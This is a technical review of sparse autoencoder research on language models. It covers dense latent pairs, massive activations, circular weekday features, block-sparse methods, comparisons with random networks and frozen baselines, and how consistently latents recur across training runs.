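Suppose a model stores position in the sentence along one direction, as a number spread evenly between −1 and 1. An SAE's latents usually cannot be negative, but a single latent could still represent the position if its activation were the position plus 1 and a constant vector in the decoder subtracted the extra 1. That latent would be on for almost every token, with an average activation of 1. Alternatively, two latents with opposite directions could represent the positive and negative values separately. Only one would be on at a time, and their total activation would average 0.5. If the SAE also has a threshold, both can be off when the position is near 0. Most sparsity penalties are therefore lower for the pair.

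*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found many such pairs. The study used published JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. For each latent, the researchers looked for another with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, and combined the two cosine similarities into a score that equals 1 for exact opposites. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2.

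### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Dense latents seem to reflect the model's activations rather than a failure of training, although sparsity penalties are supposed to prevent them and some researchers have added extra penalties to get rid of them. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They took the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents (all the vectors that their directions can build), set the activations to zero within it, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents, but it should have had many if the training procedure produced them from any data. As a control, the team instead removed the subspace of an equal number of sparse latents, and an SAE trained on those activations had far more dense latents. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense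 latents.

Dense latents therefore originate in the activations. The evidence for this is good because dense latents appear even though the SAE's training objective discourages them.

The experiment is weaker evidence about individual latents, because any other set of directions spanning the same subspace would give the same result. Sun and colleagues note that dense latents are so often active together that an SAE can reconstruct the subspace from mixtures of the true directions. The control used the same number of latents, but the dense ones probably carried more of the variance, so the test doesn't separate the effect of a signal's frequency from the effect of its size.

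The researchers compared each dense latent with properties of the text and of the model to find out what it represents. In early layers, some tracked the distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph. The paragraph latents did not respond to extra line breaks added for formatting, so they seem to follow real paragraphs. In layer 25, 40% of the dense latents lay partly in directions with almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of these latents made the predictions more confident, and the effect shrank when the researchers held the normalisation scale fixed. This pair apparently adjusts the model's confidence by changing how much normalisation shrinks everything else.

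Other dense latents seem to have no fixed meaning. The two latents in one pair tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Steering the model with either latent in such a pair moved its writing towards the topic that latent had tracked in that text. A language model judging the results could usually identify the topic from examples in the same text, but not from examples in other texts. An analyst who labelled these latents from their strongest activations across many documents would probably find no common theme.

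Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy sums of sparse features.

### One direction with most of the variance

A signal can also overwhelm a sparse code by being very large, even if only on a few tokens. Language models produce such values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates at a few positions, and the tokens that carry them attract a lot of attention from other tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured their effect on SAEs for ten language models. Large values contribute heavily to variance, so the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the models' middle layers.

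PC1 is a single line, so one opposed pair of latents would be enough to represent it, but the set of latents that represented it differed between training runs. Delisle and Tan trained several TopK SAEs on each model, changing only the random seed, and ranked the latents by how much zeroing each one worsened the model's predictions. They counted a latent as matched if its direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some direction in another run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. SAEs are known to vary from run to run, but one would expect the most important latents to vary least.

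The unmatched latents were mostly what Delisle and Tan call tiles, whose directions point partly along PC1 and partly elsewhere. To see how tiles can work, let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Two latents with directions

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

can reconstruct a signal of strength $a$ along PC1 exactly:

$$a v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-).$$

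The sideways parts cancel. This works for any angle below 90° and any choice of $u$, so there are infinitely many exact codes. TopK limits only how many latents are active, so it doesn't favor any of these codes, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting point.

This also explains why the tiles rank as important. At $\theta = 60°$, each latent has activation $a$, and setting one to zero removes half of the PC1 signal and leaves an uncancelled sideways error of about $0.87a$. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top latent's contribution, leaving PC1 intact, and this caused 88% to 100% of the damage caused by zeroing the whole latent. Much of the importance score therefore measured an error created by the removal, rather than the model's reliance on what the latent represents.

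Large signals distort reconstruction scores too. If PC1 holds a share $w$ of the variance, the fraction of variance that an SAE misses is

$$E_{\text{total}} = w\,E_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}} .$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.1% of the variance lies outside PC1. The SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

### Taking the direction out

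Delisle and Tan then subtracted the PC1 component from every activation, trained SAEs on the remainder, and added the component back after reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell in every model tested, by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the others. Part of the gain comes from freeing latents that had represented PC1. On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1.

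A simpler fix, which also worked for existing SAEs without retraining, was to leave the PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking. This raised agreement among the top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%. In Pythia-1.4B, changing a few latents chosen from the corrected ranking switched the model between "is" and "are" in 32% of tests, without switching it in a control where the subject had not changed. Changing latents from the original ranking never did this. The gains were much smaller in GPT-2 (9%) and Qwen (4%).

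The problem depends on how dominant PC1 is. PC1 held 70% and 78% of the variance in two Gemma models, and 92% and 87% of their top latents recurred even before it was removed. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top latents recurred. Some published SAEs rescale each activation vector before encoding it, which largely avoids the distorted reconstruction score. Removing PC1 did not fix the general instability, since the share of all latents that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%.

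### Agreement that comes from the penalty

Another experiment left PC1 in place and added an L1 penalty to the TopK loss. Reconstructing a signal of strength $a$ takes a total activation of $a$ with one aligned latent, but $a/\cos\theta$ with the pair of tiles, which is twice as much at 60°. The L1 penalty therefore favors the aligned latent, while TopK alone favors neither solution. In GPT-2, the penalty raised agreement among the top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 barely changed, from 64.0 to 63.5, and the SAEs missed 13.9% of the variance outside PC1 with or without the penalty.

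GPT-2 was the same throughout, and the SAEs reconstructed its activations equally well, so the rise in agreement is not evidence that the latents became more faithful. Many codes were equally good, and the penalty made every run converge on much the same one.

However, the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, so the runs did not simply replace the tiles with a single aligned latent. Partly aligned latents still made up 73% of the top 50, but most of these now recurred across runs. A likely reason is that the L1 penalty also rewards merging PC1 with features that occur alongside it, as it does in absorption. Some of the latents that recur across runs may therefore be mixtures.

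Delisle and Tan also tried much stronger penalties on Pythia-1.4B, comparing two runs at each strength:

| Weight of L1 penalty | Agreement among top 50 | L0 | Variance missed outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 64 | 22.8% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 63 | 22.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 50 | 27.3% |
| 10 | 98% | 8 | 53.5% |

With the strongest penalty, the SAEs failed to reconstruct more than half of what lay outside PC1, yet their top latents still agreed almost perfectly. The agreement after PC1 was removed is more convincing because it appeared without a new penalty and reconstruction also improved.

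### Features that need more than one dimension

A similar ambiguity arises when the feature is not a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define when a feature needs several dimensions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first, and dog breeds of the second. Points on a circle cannot be split in either way, because both coordinates are usually non-zero and knowing one narrows the other to two values.

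To find such features, the team grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at the shapes each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months. The researchers could interpret the shapes of few other groups, and they don't know whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the activation for one day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's complete vector, so the circle's two-dimensional plane carries most of what the models use for this task. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8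 answers right, so having the circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

An SAE can represent a circle exactly with four latents, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, but nearly every point then needs two active latents. A sparsity penalty discourages this and favours latents that each cover a short arc. With only one active latent per point, the average squared error is 5.0% of the circle's squared radius for eight evenly spaced latents, 1.3% for 16, and 0.3% for 32.

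In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how SAEs represent curved features such as years, colours and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B. In all five SAE designs they tried, many overlapping latents covered each feature. No design used a small, fixed group of latents or divided the feature cleanly into separate stretches. Among the latents for years, some fired once every ten years, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the difference between training runs, because latents can cover the same curve in many equally good ways.

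It's less clear that the space between the days means anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggests a continuous circle of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. But times of day moved the activation by at most 6.3°, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When the researchers moved the activation around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between.

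Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better described as seven separate states. This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, which moved activations from one day to another. The conclusion means that an SAE with one latent for each day might describe the weekdays quite well, although it would lose their order. Weekdays are unusually discrete, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour, for which boundaries between latents are more likely to be arbitrary.

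### Assumptions other than sparsity

One way to handle dense signals is to give them their own part of the decomposition. Removing PC1 does this for the single direction with the most variance. An alternative is whitening, which rescales the activations so that all directions vary by similar amounts. On Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening lowered the error outside PC1 by 39.4% and removing PC1 lowered it by 37.6%, but whitening also raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value. Neither method would catch a dense signal of ordinary size, such as position in the sentence.

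Lubana and colleagues instead choose the dense part by how predictable it is. In the language models they studied, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention over earlier tokens to predict part of each activation and applies a sparse code only to the remainder. Slowly changing information, such as the current topic, can then stay in the predicted part without using up latents. Using this part, they correctly separated stories into events and parsed sentences whose openings suggest the wrong grammar. Standard SAEs did poorly on both tasks. But an analyst still has to interpret a dense vector, and the method assumes that the new information at each token is sparse.

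One option for features with several dimensions is the design from *Structuring Sparsity*, which turns on small blocks of directions together. It keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest total activation and allows any values within them, including negative ones. A single block can therefore hold a whole circle, or a line that would otherwise need a pair of opposed directions. A signal that is always on would still take up one of the $k$ active blocks on every input.

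On artificial data made of lines and curved shapes, the best-matching block accounted for 93% to 97% of the variance of each feature on average, compared with about 53% for a standard SAE. In a vision model, blocks used about three dimensions on average even when they had 16 available, which suggests that the number used depends on the activations and not on the block size. In an older image model known for neurons that detect curves at particular angles, one block covered every angle, while separate SAE latents had each covered a narrow range.

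Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, independently tested the method on artificial data with 64 lines and 64 curved features. Blocks recovered 77% of each feature's variance on average, while single SAE latents recovered 36%. Grouping the latents after training raised the SAE's figure to as much as 65%. When features tended to occur together, this fell to 59% or lower, while the blocks were unaffected. Some curved features still split across two blocks in some runs, but every feature fit into one block in at least one of ten runs, so the splits came from training and not from the features' shapes.

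The block size is itself an assumption. Three-dimensional blocks sometimes combined up to three unrelated lines. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions so that each feature could be assigned to a block of the right size. A plain TopK rule mostly selected the larger blocks because they tend to have larger activations, and when the researchers corrected for size, it selected the smallest blocks too often. They calculated that the right assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than the one training produced.

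## Comparing trained networks and decompositions with random ones

Training a decomposition will produce latents or blocks from almost any set of activations, so researchers need a baseline without the structure they are looking for. Olshausen and Field's random templates provided one for photographs. For language models, the right baseline depends on the claim. To test whether a network learned the structure that an SAE finds, researchers can give the network random weights and train the SAE on it as usual. To test whether the SAE learned anything, they can keep the trained network and fix part of the SAE at random values. Neither comparison shows whether the latents match the features that produced the activations, which researchers can test only with artificial activations built from known features.

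Bayes' rule shows why the comparison matters. If $L$ is the claim that an SAE has found learned features, and $s$ is its score on some test, then

$$\frac{P(L \mid s)}{P(\text{not } L \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid L)}{P(s \mid \text{not } L)} \times \frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not } L)} .$$

The null model estimates $P(s \mid \text{not } L)$. If a score of 0.9 is as likely without learned features as with them, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the score is not evidence either way. So if an SAE scores the same as the null model, the test gives no evidence that the SAE worked, but it doesn't show that the SAE failed. The estimate may also be inaccurate, because the null model may contain some of the structure it is meant to lack.

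### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions of it. The first used the model's weights from before training. The second replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, which preserved the weights' overall size. The third also used this noise but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for each token every time it appeared, so the model received no information about which tokens were in the text.

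For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that a correct marking ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also much closer between the trained and random versions than between either version and the control.

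In the 70-million-parameter model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The SAEs grew too, from 32,768 latents to 262,144, because each had 64 latents per residual stream dimension. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAEs could give every token its own latent. This may be why they scored so well on random networks.

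The interpretability score was also a poor measure of SAE quality on the trained models. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents per token. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard ones, but their latents scored about as high on interpretability.

### Latents that respond to a single token

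The latents differed between the random and trained models. Heap and colleagues' printed examples from the random versions of the largest model include latents for "trainers", "papers" and "Fest". In the trained version, one latent in layer 8 responded to "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic bodies.

To measure this difference, the team took the passages that activated a latent most strongly and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$. The token entropy is

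$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t ,$$

here in bits. A latent that responds only to "Fest" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four different tokens has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. This agrees with *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026), which analysed 3.5 million latents from five trained models and found that single-token latents were concentrated in the first layer.

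High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction. The noise control had consistently high entropy, but its latents responded to many tokens for no describable reason. The trained model differed in having some latents with both high entropy and a high interpretability score. In the random models, descriptions tended to work less well for latents that responded to more tokens.

Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern in *Towards Monosemanticity* when they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the team could not make much sense of them. Heap and colleagues report that automated scores also separated the trained and random versions of that model well, which fits their own results for small models.

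An online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, compares the result to a study of a dead salmon that cast doubt on brain imaging. One commenter argued that the scores tie because single-token latents are the easiest to describe. A language model only has to name the token, and that description is easy to check. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but the model did not always name the token. It described one latent in terms of people or entities with authority over something, although the printed examples all show that latent responding to "Stark". A description this loose may still score well if the test is easy.

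### Sparsity that passes through a random network

It would be too quick to call the latents from random networks artefacts of the SAE. Suppose that an input vector $x = Dz$ is the sum of a few feature directions, which are the columns of $D$, with strengths $z$ that are mostly zero. Multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z .$$

The random matrix changes the directions but not their strengths, so the output is exactly as sparse as the input. This is why sparse coding could recover oriented edges from photographs compressed by a random matrix. Text is sparse too, so an SAE trained on a random network may describe its activations faithfully, but the structure it describes comes from the text and has passed through the network.

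This argument covers only linear layers, so Heap and colleagues tested whether it extends to nonlinear ones. They generated data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a small random MLP. They trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs, and did the same with Gaussian noise for comparison. The SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the sparse inputs than the Gaussian ones. Most of this difference disappeared after the MLP, because both sets of outputs were fairly easy to code sparsely. Real word vectors also became easier to code sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

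Random networks may thus add apparent sparsity as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in transformers. The noise control suggests that preservation matters more for the interpretability scores, because the scores fell to chance once each word lost its consistent vector, even though the network had its trained weights.

### A test that random networks fail

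Random networks do much worse on tests that depend on something the network has to compute. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used small language models trained on records of chess and Othello games. The records list only the moves, so the position of the pieces at any point depends on all the earlier moves. In Othello, for example, later moves can change a disc's colour several times. Earlier work had shown that these models represent the board and that simple classifiers can read it from their activations.

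The team trained SAEs on the sixth of eight layers and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they found the latent that best detected each fact about the board, such as a knight on f3, and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they tried to rebuild the whole position using only latents that were right about some fact at least 95% of the time. The table gives the best result for each method.

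| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random network's coverage is above zero partly because the team chose the best of thousands of latents for each fact. Its near-zero reconstruction scores show that the trained SAEs' success depends on what the networks learned. The probes scored higher than the SAEs, which shows that the SAEs missed some of what the networks learned.

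Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ from language because useful concepts in a game, such as a knight fork, are not necessarily sparse. The difference in scoring methods probably matters at least as much. Karvonen and colleagues decided in advance what the latents should detect, and chose facts that the latest move does not reveal. In the automated scoring used for language, a latent can score well by matching any describable pattern, including the presence of one word.

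### Sparse computation

A trained network might also differ from a random one in how it turns one set of features into another. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one TopK SAE on the inputs of an MLP block and another on its outputs. They then measured how strongly the output latents depend on the input latents using the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output latent $i$ changes when input latent $j$ changes slightly.

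With 32 active latents on each side, there can be up to 1,024 non-zero entries for each token. If every active output latent depended on only two inputs, there would be 64. Ordinary SAEs do nothing to reduce the number, so Farnik and colleagues added an L1 penalty on the Jacobian to the two reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}| .$$

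In Pythia-410M, the Jacobian penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries, with only a slight loss of reconstruction quality and similar interpretability scores. Since the penalty forces this sparsity, the result is little evidence about the network until we compare it with a random one. The trained model's Jacobian had substantially fewer large entries than that of a model with re-randomised weights. This difference was fairly small with ordinary SAEs, but the penalty widened it by reducing the number of large entries much more in the trained model than in the random one.

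A small Jacobian entry could be misleading if a larger change to the input latent had a large effect on the output latent. To check this, the team subtracted 1 from input latents, whose median activation was 2.5. For 97.7% of the input-output pairs they examined, the Jacobian almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent.

So sparse computation does distinguish trained from random networks here, unlike the interpretability scores. But the comparison counts entries above fixed thresholds, so it would also favour a network whose entries were smaller overall. There is another possible cause besides learned computation. By the chain rule, the Jacobian for the active latents is

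$$J = E\,W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(p)\big)\,W_1\,D ,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the block's weights and $\phi'(p)$ holds the slopes of its neurons. $D$ contains the directions of the active input latents, and $E$ the encoder weights of the active output latents. A neuron with a slope near zero contributes almost nothing, and training can silence neurons even when the data are random. A network trained on random data would therefore be a stricter null model than an untrained one. Farnik and colleagues describe their finding as preliminary, and their method covers a single MLP block at a time.

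### Autoencoders with random parts

Even if a network has learned sparse structure, an SAE could score well without finding it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this by training SAEs on ordinary language models while keeping part of each SAE at or near random values. In the frozen decoder baseline, the dictionary directions are random and fixed, and training changes only the encoder and biases. In the frozen encoder baseline, fixed random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training changes only each latent's threshold and dictionary direction. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, each dictionary direction can move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

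The researchers ran four tests, mainly on SAEs with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first measured the share of variance that the SAE explained. The second measured interpretability by having a language model use a description of each latent to judge which of 100 passages activated it, when half of them did. The third, sparse probing, found the single latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other text, and measured the accuracy of a classifier that used only that latent. In the fourth, the researchers replaced the values of some latents on a word such as "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo", trying to change the country that the model gave without changing the language.

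The paper's main comparison is 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for full SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Each figure comes from the baseline that did best on that test. No single baseline kept up on all of them, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
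| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on probing, so the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the full SAE's advantage over chance, and the frozen encoder achieved 62%. The paper notes that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. When the classifier could use five latents instead of one, the full SAE's lead grew, with a score of 0.85 against 0.80 for the best baseline.

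The editing score averages success at changing one fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the full SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so ties in these layers are uninformative.

In 30 comparisons between full SAEs and baselines, with three training runs of each, the full SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. Many of the exceptions involved the soft-frozen decoder, which was significantly worse than the full SAEs in two of six comparisons on probing and none on editing. The completely frozen baselines were significantly worse in 19 of 24 comparisons on probing and 20 of 24 on editing. With only three runs, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally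 good.

### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen baseline came from observing that one JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions had barely moved. *Sanity Checks* therefore suggests that SAEs may do well mainly by using nearly random directions efficiently. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) similarly reports that, when computing power was limited, reconstruction could look finished even though the similarity between dictionaries from different runs was within 1.5% of the similarity between random dictionaries.

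But a cosine of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning. A direction at this limit can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training can choose $u$ freely. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. A soft-frozen latent can raise this to about 0.6, which is 30 times as much.

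The sum of several latents can match a feature more closely than any one of them does. If four unit-length latents each have a component of 0.6 along the same feature, their sum has a component of 2.4 along it. Their random parts are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they add up to a length of only about 1.6. The sum then has a cosine of about 0.83 with the feature.

The paper calculates a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any latent can point exactly at a given feature. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't rule out latents that contain a large learned component.

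The researchers also tried tighter limits, and concluded that probing and editing scores hardly depend on them. Adding their results for a completely frozen decoder with the same kind of random start gives a different picture for editing:

| Minimum cosine with random start | Largest learned component | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
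| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement in editing and reconstruction comes with the first small amount of learning, so the soft-frozen SAE's success at editing is poor evidence that random directions are enough. The probing scores support the paper better, since they are no higher with a partly learned dictionary than with a frozen one.

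Probing and interpretability scores, however, depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have normally trained encoders, so their scores on these tests do not come from random latents. The frozen encoder is the better null model for these tests. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so a sizeable minority of random directions in a trained network look meaningful, although the frozen encoder did not match the full SAE.

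The paper presents its findings as a criticism of current tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". It recommends training all three baselines alongside any newly proposed SAE and reporting the gap on each test separately.

### Recovering known features

A full SAE could beat every baseline and still have the wrong features, because any method that fits the activations will reconstruct them better than a random dictionary. Drawing the frozen directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations was enough to raise explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57. To check the features themselves, *Sanity Checks* uses artificial activations like those in the toy models used to study L0, but with far more features per dimension.

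The researchers drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct L0, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. Every feature was equally common in the uniform setting, while in the long-tailed setting the most common appeared on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million.

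In the uniform setting, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found three out of 3,200. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so a lack of information can't explain why the other methods failed. The paper suggests that TopK's fixed limit on active latents for each input leaves fewer alternative codes for training to settle on.

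In the long-tailed setting, all four methods explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. These percentages count rare and common features equally. Given the experiment's feature distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE that recovers 8% of the features may therefore describe much of what is active on a typical input, but it would be poor at finding rare features, which may be the ones that matter in a search for unusual behaviour.

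The ranking of methods may not hold in general. *Sanity Checks* found that on the *SynthSAEBench* data, TopK again matched the true directions best and Matryoshka SAEs did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents on the same data. Differences in training settings or scoring probably explain the disagreement.

Recovery rates also depend heavily on how crowded the features are. In Heap and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs with a well-chosen L1 penalty recovered the features almost perfectly. The compressed-sensing estimate $k\log(n/k)$, with a constant of 1, puts the number of dimensions needed to recover those features at about 23, and the data had 256. For the data in *Sanity Checks*, the estimate is about 101 dimensions, and the data had 100.

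*Sanity Checks* argues that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated. Correlation does make the test harder, but real activations may have fewer active features per dimension, which would make it easier. The Gemma SAEs with an L0 of 160 have about 7 active latents for every 100 dimensions, compared with 20 active features in the artificial data. Neither the 7–9% nor the 99.9% is therefore a reliable estimate of the share of a language model's features that an SAE recovers.

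## Testing a decomposition by repetition and intervention

Some tests don't require a random baseline or a list of known features. Researchers can retrain an SAE and check whether the same latents appear, or change a model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as they would expect from the latents. Another test, from neuroscience, measures how sparsity changes as a network learns.

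### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so they matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

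Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. The share of latents with a match rose only slowly as more SAEs were trained. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but some unmatched ones were also easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

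Good reconstruction doesn't rule out this disagreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest amount gave reconstructions that preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the largest. But only 2% of the latents in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens closely matched latents in the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% at 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents under certain conditions. The conditions include that the training objective has a single best dictionary and that training finds it, and more data alone doesn't guarantee either.

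### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the dictionaries were smaller and the test ignored the encoder. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

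The unstable latents contributed less to the model's predictions. Removing a random set of them damaged those predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, even though stable latents fired only about 2.4 times as often. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan also found a weak tendency for important ones to recur more often, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19. Their finding that the most important latents recur least seems to contradict this, but the latents responsible for it made up only about 1% of each dictionary.

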